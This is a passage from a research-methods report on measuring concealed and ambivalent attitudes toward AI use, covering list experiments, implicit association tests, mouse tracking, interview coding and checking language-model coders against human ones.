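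A much larger study produced a lower figure than Newton's list estimate of 26.4% for AI users. Igor Chirikov and colleagues used an indirect method in a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities in spring 2024. In an interview with Kapoor for the University of California, Chirikov reported that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

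Chirikov calls the American estimate conservative because it covers only use that students recognised as against the rules. The estimate is also old for such a fast-moving subject, as Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026) argues. Chirikov said the survey already felt as if it came "from a past life".

### How indirect questions go wrong

*The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of evidence on social desirability bias, warns that methods meant to reduce the bias can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. A statement about cheating stands out in a list about summer courses and good marks, and it may make students more cautious.

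Newton's pilot study shows how easily participants can get confused. An attention check listed several statements, of which only the fifth was true. The right answer was 1, but many participants entered 5, giving the true statement's position in the list instead of how many statements were true. Newton reworded the instructions and added an example before the main study.

Careless answers can also inflate an estimate. Suppose 10% of people pick a number at random. With four harmless statements, their answers average 2 in the control group, where the options run from 0 to 4, and 2.5 in the treatment group, where they run from 0 to 5. This difference adds 5 percentage points to the estimate even if nobody has done the sensitive thing. About a third of the students in Nguyen and Goto's study would have had to answer at random to raise the estimate from 9.6% to 23.7%, so carelessness is unlikely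 to explain the whole gap.

Newton's design avoids this bias. The treatment group could choose "0 or 7" as a single answer, so nobody had to confess by choosing 7. Newton counted this answer as 0, so random answers would average 3 in both groups.

However, Newton recruited the two groups in alternating batches instead of assigning each person at random. One of the harmless statements was about wearing reading glasses, so the estimate would shift if one group happened to contain more people who wear them. A difference of only 0.1 in the average number of true harmless statements moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

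Small subgroups can produce impossible results. Among newly enrolled women, Nguyen and Goto's control group averaged 1.875 and the treatment group 1.775, which implies that −10% of these women had cheated. Nguyen and Goto report this as no proof of cheating, but the margin of error is about 25 points, so the result is also compatible with 15% having cheated. They conclude that women cheat more in later years by comparing this figure with an estimate of 33%, so their conclusion depends partly on an impossible estimate.

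Some people hide the truth from themselves, which Imas discusses in relation to methods that use a randomising device, such as a coin. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 600 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 100 are about 20% of the 500 or so who answered truthfully.

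According to Imas, such methods work better against fear of other people's reactions than against reluctance to admit something to oneself. The same should apply to list experiments. If Joan has persuaded herself that the chatbot only "tidies up" her applications, she won't count the statement about passing off AI writing as her own, no matter how private her answer is.

### Usage logs

People can also be honestly wrong about how much they use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. On average, participants believed they were using AI less than they were. Researchers can correct this kind of mistake with a record of actual use, but not by making responses anonymous.

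Logs are also an imperfect measure of AI use. An employer's records would not include what Joan does on her phone, and they might include an unrequested AI summary above her search results. They would show that she opened a chatbot, but not whether she used its text or told Peter about it. People with the most to hide are also probably the least willing to share their records, so a sample of volunteers may make people seem more open about their AI use than they are.

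A partial remedy is to ask for permission only after people finish the survey, and to request just the number of days they used a chatbot. Researchers can then compare the survey answers of people who agree and people who refuse. Large differences would suggest that the logs don't represent everyone.

### Choosing a method

Researchers should first find out whether the behaviour is sensitive. The Decoder reports that 95% of British undergraduates in a December 2025 survey said they used AI in at least one form. At most 5% could be hiding it, so a list experiment on "any use" would add a large margin of error and little information. A direct question is better when people admit a behaviour this freely.

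The direct question should describe an action instead of asking people to condemn it. In the same survey, 25% said they generated text with AI and edited it before submitting their work, nearly three times the share who told Newton they had cheated. The surveys were sixteen months apart and used different questions, but people may be more willing to say what they did than to call it cheating.

A list experiment makes sense when people risk punishment or disgrace and the researcher can recruit several thousand of them. The researcher should use a small pilot to check that participants understand the counting task. Adding a third group whose extra statement is false for everyone, such as "I have walked on the Moon", also helps. The estimate for that statement should be close to zero, and a clearly higher one means people are answering carelessly.

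Researchers who want to relate AI use to each person's ambivalence or guilt need individual answers, which a list experiment can't provide. They can ask directly about specific tasks and check the answers against usage logs from people who agree to share them. Questions about peers are easy to add and worth including, but they are a better measure of what people think is normal than of what people do.

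Researchers could test whether people hide their AI use because they fear punishment by running the same list experiment and direct question in organisations that ban AI and in similar ones that allow it. If the gap between the list estimate and the direct estimate almost disappears where AI is allowed, fear of punishment is a likely cause. If the gap remains, people may be hiding their use out of guilt, shame or fear of their colleagues' opinion, and researchers would need to ask about each separately to find out which.

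## Using reaction times and mouse movements

A list experiment hides each person's answer, but it still depends on people answering truthfully. With an implicit measure, researchers infer people's evaluations from their speed or movement instead of asking for them. If Joan wanted to seem relaxed about AI, she could easily tick "not at all bad" on a questionnaire, but she would find it harder to control how fast she presses a key or how straight she moves a mouse.

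*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) recommends using "implicit" only to describe the method, so that it means "measured indirectly". Many people take the word to mean unconscious, but a quick reaction against AI doesn't show that someone is unaware of disliking it.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) dates from 1998, and more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have used it. People sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. The test assumes that they are faster when two things they associate with each other share a key.

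Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users’ Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, used the test to compare AI with humans. They chose five pictures of AI and five of people doing the same jobs, such as a delivery drone and a delivery boy, or a driverless car and a human driver. They added five pleasant words, such as "joyful", and five unpleasant ones, such as "nasty". This is one of their four versions:

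| Block | Left key | Right key | Items to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | AI | 20 |
| 2 | Good | Bad | 20 |
| 3 | Humans or good | AI or bad | 20 |
| 4 | Humans or good | AI or bad | 40 |
| 5 | Bad | Good | 20 |
| 6 | Humans or bad | AI or good | 20 |
| 7 | Humans or bad | AI or good | 40 |

Fietta and colleagues treated the short blocks as practice and analysed blocks 4 and 7. People who have got used to one pairing may respond slowly after the switch, so the four versions varied which pairing came first and which side each label was on.

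The score, called D, is:

D = (average time when AI shares a key with "good" − average time when AI shares a key with "bad") ÷ standard deviation of the times in both blocks together

Suppose Joan takes 820 milliseconds on average when AI shares a key with "good" and 740 when it shares one with "bad", and her times have a standard deviation of 200. Her score is (820 − 740) ÷ 200, or 0.40, which indicates a preference for humans over AI. Dividing by the standard deviation makes fast and slow people easier to compare. Someone who took twice as long on everything would have a difference of 160 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 400, and would also score 0.40.

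Fietta and colleagues counted scores above 0.2 as a preference for humans, scores below −0.2 as a preference for AI, and everything in between as neutral. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) called a score of about 0.15 a slight preference, 0.35 moderate and 0.65 strong. A score of 0.18 is therefore neutral in one study and a slight preference in the other. Researchers can also handle errors, very slow answers and practice blocks in many ways. *Should We Stop Looking for a Better Scoring Algorithm* (Richetin, Costantini and colleagues, 2015) combined such choices into 420 scoring methods. As with ambivalence formulas, researchers should choose a method before they see the results.

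### A study from before ChatGPT

Fietta and colleagues collected their data between 29 December 2020 and 6 January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. They recruited 1,139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 829 after removing those who had not finished, had failed attention checks or had pressed keys at random. The participants were far from typical, since they earned ten cents each and about a quarter of them (216) worked in AI.

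After the test, participants gave their opinion of AI on a five-point scale.

| | Against AI | Neutral | In favour of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Association Test | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Direct question | 6% | 23% | 70% |

For 87% of participants (723 people), the test result and the stated opinion fell into different categories. Of these, 704 were more negative on the test. Fietta and colleagues conclude that attitudes to technology "suffer from unconscious and innate biases".

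The 87% mismatch rate is about what we would expect if people's test results were unrelated to their stated opinions. The expected share of matches would be 0.77 × 0.06 for people who are against AI on both measures, plus 0.17 × 0.23 for neutral and 0.06 × 0.70 for in favour, which comes to about 13%. The mismatch rate therefore shows only that the test classified most people as against AI while most people said they were for it. It is not evidence that particular people have a dislike of AI that their stated opinions conceal.

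The two measures also differ in that the question was about AI alone, whereas the test compared AI with humans. A person can like AI but like people more without having any bias to explain. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are hard to compare, and suggest asking people how good it is to use AI instead of a human for a task such as delivering packages.

They also acknowledge that their pictures showed AI only as a replacement for people. The test included nothing like Joan's chatbot, which helps her write. Most of the AI pictures showed machines such as drones and cars, so a dislike of machinery could produce the same scores. The study is best read as showing how one online sample reacted to automation before chatbots became common.

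Diana and colleagues gave similar tests to about 320 Dutch and Japanese people, with pictures of robots or computer-generated characters in place of AI. Average scores were between 0.26 and 0.32, lower than Fietta's results might suggest. Dutch participants who were more negative about robots on a questionnaire also showed a stronger preference for humans over robots in the tests, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Among Japanese participants, the correlations were close to zero. Neither group's questionnaire answers were related to its scores for computer-generated characters, perhaps because the questionnaire was about robots.

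Some newer AI studies apply the term "implicit" to other methods. *Eyes can tell* used eye movements to study attitudes towards paintings made by an image generator, and people seemed to prefer paintings they assumed were by humans. In *Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence*, "implicit bias" means a dislike of AI-written text among readers who don't know that AI wrote it. These readers are judging the prose, so the result can't be compared with an IAT score. Neither study measures how people feel about their own use of a chatbot.

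### Why the test suits ambivalence poorly

Joan associates her chatbot strongly with both good and bad things. In an IAT, she might sort AI pictures as quickly with pleasant words as with unpleasant ones and score close to zero. Her brother, who has few associations with AI, good or bad, might also score close to zero. Like a bipolar question, the test therefore doesn't distinguish ambivalence from indifference.

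Joan's score also depends on her view of humans, so it would rise if she came to like her colleagues more, even if her view of AI stayed the same. *Blind spots of psychotherapists?* studied the stigma of mental illness using a variant without this comparison, called the single-category IAT. In a version about AI, people would sort only AI pictures alongside the good and bad words. The score would then concern AI alone, but it would still be a single difference between good and bad associations.

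Some psychologists look for ambivalence in the gap between a person's test result and their stated opinion. Fietta and colleagues call this gap "implicit ambivalence". They describe one theory in which people form a new opinion while the old one stays in memory. Joan may have grown up with films about murderous robots, and those associations could slow her responses on the test years after she came to like her chatbot. Fietta and colleagues cite research in which people with larger gaps examined relevant information more carefully, possibly to reduce their discomfort.

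That research is a reason to study the gap, but the gap does not measure whether people feel torn. Fietta and colleagues asked participants how favourable they were to AI and how much it scared them, but not whether they felt conflicted. Gaps of this kind also occur more often than not, according to *The Gender Violence*, a paper on an IAT about partner violence. Counting every gap as ambivalence would therefore classify almost everybody as ambivalent about almost everything.

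Researchers could test the idea by adding a question on subjective ambivalence. They would then have to check, as Locke and Braun did for ambivalence scores, whether the test score and the stated opinion predict the answers better when the size of the gap between them is included.

### Reliability and the meaning of zero

People's IAT scores change a good deal from one occasion to the next. Greenwald and colleagues, who defend the test, report an average correlation of 0.50 between two attempts by the same people, based on 58 studies. Responses within a single sitting are more consistent, with an average alpha of 0.80.

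Suppose scores on an AI test average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly as in the study by Diana and colleagues. If Joan scores 0.40 today, the best guess for her score next month is 0.35, with a 95% range of about −0.16 to 0.86. That range runs from a slight preference for AI to a strong preference for humans, by the labels used in that study.

Greenwald and colleagues agree that one test cannot diagnose an individual. They compare it to a blood pressure reading, which doctors repeat before drawing conclusions. They report that averaging eight tests per person reached a reliability of 0.89, but few people would take eight tests for a survey about AI. Greenwald and colleagues consider a single test adequate for comparing the averages of large groups, because random errors largely cancel out.

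IAT scores contain random error, and a score of zero may also not mean that someone has no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued that in tests on race, the true point of no preference was about half a standard deviation above zero, so the test overestimated the share of people with an implicit preference for white people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues responded with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. They tested predictions about how three related IAT scores should fit together, which should hold only if zero means no preference, and estimated the error in the zero point at −0.005.

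That is good evidence for the tests in those studies, but zero may not be the right neutral point for a new test with different pictures. Shifting the zero point by half a standard deviation would halve the average preference for humans that Diana and colleagues found. Greenwald and colleagues warn that a category will wrongly look negative if people don't know it or find its pictures hard to sort. If someone has to think about whether a picture of a production line shows AI or humans, their score may partly reflect confusion.

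### Does the test predict what people do?

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that IATs add almost nothing to ordinary questions. If IATs detected something that people can't or won't report, they should agree more closely with other implicit measures of the same attitude than with self-reports. In one large dataset, the race IAT correlated at 0.31 with people's own ratings but at only 0.24 with another reaction-time measure. For political orientation, the figures were 0.63 and 0.38. Schimmack concludes that the tests measure mostly the same attitudes as questionnaires, with more error.

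Two defenders of the test, Vianello and Bar-Anan, analysed the same dataset with a different statistical model and reached a different conclusion. The coefficients in the table come from a model that also includes the self-reported attitude. A coefficient further from zero means a stronger prediction.

| What the implicit score predicts | Vianello and Bar-Anan | Schimmack |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with people of another race | −0.12 (significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
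| Voting intentions | 0.16 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Past voting | 0.66 (significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

Schimmack points out that his model is simpler and fits the data better. He also finds the result for past voting hard to believe, since the implicit and self-reported political attitudes in the model correlate at 0.9, so neither can predict much that the other doesn't. The same doubt applies to the whole table, because when two attitudes are so similar, small changes to a model can change which one appears to predict the outcome.

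In another reply, Kurdi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which IATs did improve predictions of behaviour. Schimmack calculates from it that even a perfectly reliable test would explain about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what self-reports explain, and that real tests would explain less. Kurdi and colleagues also argue that attitudes depend on the situation as well as the person, in which case some of the change in scores between two attempts reflects a real change in attitude. Schimmack responds with a study of more than 3,000 medical students, whose scores on two IATs correlated at about 0.4 whether they took them a few years apart or six years apart. If attitudes kept shifting, the correlation should have been lower over the longer period.

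The defenders' best argument, which *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* attributes to Greenwald and colleagues, is that small effects can matter in a large population. Suppose half of all workers adopt a new AI tool, and a test that divides workers into two equal groups explains 2% of the variation in adoption. Then 57% of one group and 43% of the other would adopt the tool, a difference that a company would notice. But the argument works only if the 2% is real. The studies by Fietta and by Diana did not measure behaviour, so they can't show whether an IAT about AI predicts anything that a direct question would miss.

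An implicit measure should be most useful where people have strong reasons to hide their attitudes. People rarely have such reasons when the subject is AI. Most people in the Quinnipiac poll told a telephone interviewer that they were concerned about AI. People do hide their own AI use, but an IAT can't detect use.

### How mouse tracking works

Mouse tracking is better suited to measuring ambivalence because it records the conflict between two answers while a person is choosing. In *The path of ambivalence*, Iris Schneider and colleagues had students judge words or pictures. Each student clicked a start button at the bottom centre of the screen, saw an item such as the word "euthanasia", and moved the cursor to "positive" in one top corner or "negative" in the other.

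The brain begins to prepare a movement before the person has decided, so a briefly dominant evaluation can draw the hand towards its answer even if the person ends up choosing the other one. Software recorded the cursor's position about 70 times a second. It then converted every path to 101 equal time steps so that the researchers could average answers that took different lengths of time.

The software measures the pull of the rejected answer by drawing a straight line from the start of the cursor's path to its end and finding the point where the path strayed furthest from the line towards that answer. The distance from that point to the line is the maximum deviation. Measuring the whole area between the path and the line instead gave almost the same results.

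For an illustration, take a screen 2 units wide and 1.5 units high, the proportions that the software uses. Joan chooses "positive" in the top right corner, which is 1 unit to the right of the start and 1.5 units above it. If she moves straight up for 1 unit before turning towards her answer, her maximum deviation is:

1 ÷ √(1² + 1.5²) = 0.55

If she turns after 0.6 units, the deviation is 0.33. These are the average deviations for ambivalent and one-sided words in the first of Schneider's three studies.

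| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 49 | 38 | 45 |
| Ambivalent topics | Abortion, euthanasia, organ donation, alcohol | Pictures of beer, a hamburger, chocolate, fries | Both sets as words, without alcohol |
| Pull (ambivalent / one-sided) | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.48 / 0.19 |
| Response time in milliseconds (ambivalent / one-sided) | 1,475 / 1,271 | 1,518 / 1,251 | 1,563 / 1,241 |
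| Correlation between pull and felt ambivalence | Not significant | 0.40 | 0.34 |

In every study, mouse paths curved more for ambivalent topics, and the pull between the two answers peaked later. Students also took longer to answer, but those who took longest were not the ones with the most curved paths. Slowness must therefore have causes besides this pull. For example, people may be weighing more information or finding a topic harder to bring to mind.

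The first study compared topics like euthanasia with simple words like "sunshine", so unfamiliarity might have explained the result. The second study included beer and apples, which are about equally familiar, and the effect still appeared, although it was smaller. In the third study, the pull was much stronger for abortion, euthanasia and organ donation (0.70) than for unhealthy food (0.26).

None of the three studies compared ambivalent topics with neutral ones. That comparison matters most for telling Joan from her brother, because a person with no opinion might also move the mouse back and forth between the answers. Schneider and Mattes (2021), in *Mix is different from nix*, therefore asked 250 people to judge neutral, ambivalent and one-sided items. The mouse paths for ambivalent and neutral items had distinct patterns, which suggests that mouse tracking detects more than difficulty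 or uncertainty. An IAT score near zero can't distinguish ambivalence from neutrality.

Mouse tracking has mostly shown that some topics produce more conflict than others. It is harder to show that one person is more conflicted than another, because each person's average comes from only a few movements. Participants in Schneider's first study judged each ambivalent topic twice, and those in the second did so only once.

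### When movements and answers disagree

*Torn Between Love and Hate* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2024) reports four mouse-tracking experiments on attitudes toward robots, with 411 participants in total. Participants consistently gave more conflicting evaluations of robots than of one-sided items and said they felt more torn about robots. They also took longer to judge robots. The results for their mouse paths were inconsistent and seemed to depend on which robot-related item they judged. Stapels's dissertation, *Ambivalence in attitudes towards robots* (2022), likewise concludes that behavioural signs of conflict depended on the type of robot.

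When pull and self-reports did not match in their own studies, Schneider and colleagues suggested that people are not always aware of their conflicting evaluations. This can't explain the robot experiments, where people reported a conflict that their movements did not reliably show. They may have settled the conflict before moving the mouse, which would produce slow answers with straight paths. The questions may instead have led them to think of advantages and disadvantages that had not occurred to them during the mouse task, or the movements may have been too noisy to show a real conflict every time. How much paths curve can also depend on the set-up, such as whether people have to start moving before they see the item.

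Noise may explain much of the disagreement among Schneider's studies as well. With 44 people, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.58. The third study also found no significant correlation when the researchers analysed food and abstract topics separately. The three studies are too small to show whether pull and felt ambivalence are closely related, loosely related or nearly independent.

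Researchers shouldn't use mouse movements to overrule what people say. If Joan says she is torn about her chatbot but moves the cursor straight to "positive", she may have made up her mind for today while still holding both positive and negative evaluations. Her ratings on split questions would record those evaluations, while her cursor path would show only how much they competed during one decision of about a second and a half.

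### When these methods are worth the cost

An IAT like Fietta's involves sorting 180 items, and Diana and colleagues estimated that theirs took about six minutes, whereas a pair of split questions takes a few seconds. Reaction-time studies also lose many participants. Fietta and colleagues removed 139 people for random key presses, and Diana and colleagues excluded 270 of 669 recruits because their data were incomplete. Software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Fietta and colleagues used iatgen, a tool for building IATs in online surveys, and *Implicit association tests for all* describes its use in other languages and offline. Mouse tracking is harder to use in national surveys because many people answer on phones.

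In a poll about AI, money is usually better spent on more respondents or better questions than on implicit measures, which make more sense in experiments about how a conflict unfolds. For example, mouse tracking can help show whether people feel pulled in both directions when they first see a task or only as they are about to answer, because it records when the pull is strongest. It is also useful when asking people about mixed feelings might create those feelings.

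A study of chatbot users could include tasks such as "AI spell-checking" and "an AI-written condolence letter", along with a one-sided item such as "holiday" and a neutral one such as "stapler". Participants should do the mouse task first and answer the split questions afterwards. If the paths for the condolence letter resemble those for the stapler, the mouse data provide no evidence of ambivalence, however much the paths curve. Each task should appear several times, with the two answers swapping positions halfway through so that right-handed people don't seem to favour one answer.

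### Why neither method isolates guilt

An IAT that replaced "good" and "bad" with words such as "innocent" and "guilty" would measure how closely people associate AI with guilt, not whether they feel guilty. A teacher who has never used a chatbot but catches students cheating with one every week could get a high score. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* adapted the IAT to questionable research practices, another morally doubtful behaviour. A scientist who quickly pairs these practices with success may have seen colleagues benefit from them, and need not have used them or feel bad about them.

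Mouse tracking has a similar limitation. If Joan's cursor bends towards "negative" on its way to "positive", she may be thinking of Peter, her fading writing skills or a data centre's electricity bill. Changing the answers to "I feel guilty" and "I don't feel guilty" would name the emotion, but it would also make the task a direct question about guilt, which is open to social desirability bias. Her path could then curve because she feels guilty and doesn't want to admit it, or because she feels no guilt and thinks a decent person would.

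## Coding mixed feelings in interviews, open answers and online discussion

Joan could tell a researcher in her own words why she hesitated before choosing "positive". To compare her answer with hundreds of others, researchers sort what people say into categories, which they call coding. It takes six steps:

1. Choose the texts, such as interviews, open survey answers or forum posts.
2. Choose the unit, meaning what counts as one case (a sentence, a post or a person).
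3. Write a codebook, a list of labels with rules for applying them.
4. Code the texts, with at least two people working separately on some of the same ones.
5. Check how well the coders agree, and rewrite the rules for any code they apply differently.
6. Count the cases.

Content analysts count codes, while discourse analysts look at what a speaker is trying to achieve. If an interviewee says she uses a chatbot "only for first drafts", a content analyst may record a limit on her use. A discourse analyst would notice that she is defending herself before anybody has criticised her. The two approaches work well together if the codebook has a code for such defences.

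### Choosing the texts and the unit

People's answers depend heavily on the interviewer's questions. *Disclose with Care* (2026) includes an interview question about whether people have used AI for job interviews in a way they "prefer not to share openly". That question will probably elicit more reports of concealment than a general question about AI at work, so researchers shouldn't compare the number of reports from each.

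The choice of unit, such as posts or people, can change the conclusion. Suppose a researcher finds 50 forum posts that praise AI and 50 that express fear of it. These counts could come from 100 people who wrote one post each, which would mean the forum is divided, or from 50 people who each wrote one post of each kind, many of whom may be ambivalent.

Group averages can also hide whether individuals have mixed feelings. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had an AI system interview 1,250 professionals about their work (Anthropic, 2025). As groups, game developers and visual artists showed high satisfaction with AI and elevated worry. The same people may be both satisfied and worried, or some may be satisfied and others worried. Anthropic published the transcripts, so other researchers can check.

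Coding units can also be too small. If Joan says that her chatbot saves time and then that it harms her writing, coding each sentence separately produces one positive and one negative code but does not record Joan as ambivalent. It is usually best to code short passages and then combine the codes for each person.

To count as ambivalence, a positive and a negative evaluation must be about the same thing at the same time. One of the computing students interviewed by Hamilton and colleagues silently judged classmates who used ChatGPT, although she used it herself. Her disapproval of their use doesn't show that she has mixed feelings about her own. Someone who disliked AI two years ago and likes it now has changed their mind, and may not be ambivalent.

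### A short codebook

| Code | Apply it when the person | Do not apply it when the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | Evaluates the same thing both positively and negatively | Likes one use and dislikes another, or has changed their mind |
| Qualified support | Approves of AI within a limit or on a condition | Approves without any limit |
| Guilt | Says or clearly implies that they did wrong by using AI | Only fears being caught, or only feels embarrassed or less able |
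| Justification | Argues that their use is acceptable or unavoidable | Only mentions a benefit |
| Concealment | Has hidden their use or let someone believe something false | Has simply never had reason to mention it |

One answer can receive several codes. Coders should record whether each evaluation is about the person's own use of AI, other people's use or society's adoption of it. They should also record what any guilt is about and whether the person seems torn.

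Here are two invented answers. Joan says, "It saves me an hour on every application, but it's ruining my writing. Peter thinks I do it all myself, and I let him. I feel rotten about that. Then again, we're two people short." Ruth, a bookkeeper, says, "I'm all for it for spelling and spreadsheets, as long as somebody checks the result. I'd never use it to write to a bereaved family. It hasn't come up with my boss."

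| Code | Joan | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | Yes (saves an hour, ruins her writing) | No |
| Qualified support | No | Yes (spelling and spreadsheets, if somebody checks) |
| Guilt | Yes ("I feel rotten about that") | No |
| Justification | Yes ("we're two people short") | No |
| Concealment | Yes ("I let him") | No |

Ruth approves of some uses of AI and rejects another, but she gives no sign of mixed feelings about any of them, so coding her as ambivalent would be hasty. Joan never says "guilty", so a keyword search would miss her guilt. She says she feels rotten, and a coder has to read the preceding sentence to see that she feels this way about misleading Peter rather than about using AI as such.

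Ruth's silence towards her boss is harder to code. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) faced similar cases in *The Fabricated Front*, which used Anthropic's 1,250 transcripts to study what AI use hides from colleagues. They coded an issue as "clear" if the worker named it, and as "potential" if the worker described something that could hide information without saying that it did. Ruth's silence would count as "potential". A fact-checker who told Anthropic's interviewer "I don't tell anyone my process" is a clear case of concealment.

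The same study shows why concealment and guilt need separate codes. Where AI could mask a worker's uncertainty, the worker created or allowed the false impression in 93% of cases and resisted it in only 2%. Van Nuenen and colleagues noticed little concern about this in the interviews. Coding concealment as guilt would have made these workers look much guiltier than they sounded.

A codebook also needs testing on real texts before the main coding begins. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), two analysts separately coded the same three transcripts and merged their codes into one codebook. They then divided the other twelve transcripts between them and reviewed each other's work. The analyst who had not conducted the sessions coded the three shared transcripts first, to limit the influence of the other analyst's memories.

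### Nineteen students and three academics

Hamilton and colleagues used a looser procedure for their interviews with 19 computing students. Four researchers coded the transcripts independently and met to compare their readings, but did not try to agree on one correct coding. They paid special attention to accounts that didn't fit a theme and used them to revise it. This approach helps researchers discover what people feel, but it is a poor way to count how many feel it. One of the few counts they give is that eight students told only certain people about their AI use, such as close friends or people who already used it openly.

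Most of the students hid their AI use from classmates and teachers, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Several described repeatedly feeling bad about using AI, resolving to stop, and using it again when an assignment was due. One student felt shame and guilt for a couple of days, until the next assignment. Another said, "I have no other choice but to use this." A coder would mark that as justification, though the student may also have sincerely felt trapped. Some students compared their use to addiction, though the interviewers had never introduced the word.

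Students' own words for their feelings do not always match the codebook. One felt "really guilty that I should have known how to do this". Under Miceli and Castelfranchi's proposed definitions, falling short of what one should be able to do is closer to shame. Coders should record the person's word and choose the code whose definition fits the feeling described, so that other researchers can see where the two differ.

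Interviews can also change what people feel, so some of the mixed feelings in a transcript may have formed during the interview. One student said that talking about AI use was "making me have more realizations" because nobody ever discussed it so deeply.

*Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (Aal, Aal and colleagues, 2025) is an autoethnography in which three academics describe their own AI use. One had to give a formal response to three conference presentations and let ChatGPT draft it from brief summaries. The audience praised the response, but the academic felt guilty rather than proud and thought that admitting the help could damage their reputation. This one person's account contains a benefit, guilt and concealment.

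Another of the three felt guilty about using AI to translate and polish texts, because he felt responsible for preserving his native Belarusian, a vulnerable language. None of the six sources of guilt listed earlier in this report covers this reason. Open accounts are useful for finding such gaps, and a codebook should always include an "other" category.

Three accounts can't show how common these feelings are. The three academics also co-wrote a paper that recommends turning guilt into growth, which may have influenced how they told their stories. They used ChatGPT to make the accounts more readable and DeepL to translate German transcripts into English, so a coder shouldn't read much into whether an account uses the word "guilt" or "shame".

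### Why a single sentiment score hides mixed feelings

Sentiment analysis software rates how positive or negative a text is. Suppose it scores sentences from −1 to +1 and gives +0.8 to Joan's remark about saving an hour and −0.8 to her remark about her writing. Her average is 0, which is also what her brother's "It was all right" might score. The average hides her ambivalence, as a bipolar question would, so researchers should again keep the positive and negative scores separate.

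A classifier can pass a standard test and still handle texts that express mixed feelings badly. Anthropic tested one on film reviews for an earlier study, and it was right 92.4% of the time. The test allowed only two answers, positive or negative, so it didn't measure how the classifier handles a review that is both.

The sentiment of a passage can also differ from the speaker's attitude to AI. One soldier quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* described dead people lying nearby in the war in Ukraine, and said that AI friends "pulled me back to life". The soldier's view of AI is warm even though most of the words are grim.

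Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, report a much larger attempt to score open answers automatically. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific and asked each for a metaphor for how AI works. They analyzed 11,790 valid metaphors. The answers they excluded included 276 that appeared to be written by a chatbot. Software grouped similar answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%, while only 0.5% of answers called AI a thief.

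The researchers also scored how warm each metaphor was. Software turned every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The score was:

warmth = similarity between the metaphor's embedding and (average embedding of warm words − average embedding of cold words)

This method puts warmth and coldness on one scale from −1 to 1. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be "gentle and loving" but may suddenly bite. The method gave this answer a negative warmth score, which didn't capture the affectionate half. It also made plain mistakes, giving positive warmth scores to "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears".

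Average warmth rose by 41% over the period, and the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. Random mistakes may largely cancel out in monthly averages of about a thousand answers, so the trends could well be real. But they don't show whether people became less ambivalent. Average warmth could rise because people who once compared AI to a biting dog lost their fear of it, or because they stayed afraid but grew fonder of it.

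The 20 types don't reveal ambivalence either, because the researchers grouped metaphors by subject. The "animal" type includes both a "tame wolf" that is cool but potentially dangerous and a dog that learns tricks. The metaphors still help explain trust in AI. Demographics and AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphor types and scores raised this to 21%. The dataset is public, so anyone could recode it to identify answers with both a good side and a bad one.

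### Checking a language model against human coders

Language models can apply a codebook to thousands of answers in an afternoon. To find out whether they do it well, researchers have people code a sample without seeing the model's labels. In this invented example, a person and a model code 100 answers for guilt:

| | Model: guilt | Model: no guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: guilt | 5 | 5 | 10 |
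| Person: no guilt | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds excellent. But a model that never found any guilt would also agree with the person 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If both coders applied the guilt code to 10% of answers at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is then:

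(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. The model and the person each coded 10% of people as feeling guilty, but the model found only half of the person's cases. The overall percentage might be usable, but a comparison between people who feel guilty and those who don't would not be.

Researchers should calculate kappa for each code separately. Van Nuenen and colleagues had two people code 50 transcripts for five issues and compared the results with a model's labels. Across all five issues, the model agreed with one person on 83% of the judgements (kappa 0.66) and with the other on 86% (kappa 0.70). For one issue, whether workers could account for what AI had helped them produce, the kappas were only 0.24 and 0.26. The people applied this code more readily than the model did, so they would probably have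 found the issue in more than the 45% of all interviews where the model found it.

The two people agreed almost perfectly, but only after discussing some of their disagreements, so Van Nuenen and colleagues don't present that figure as independent agreement. A fairer standard for a model is how well two people agree before they talk.

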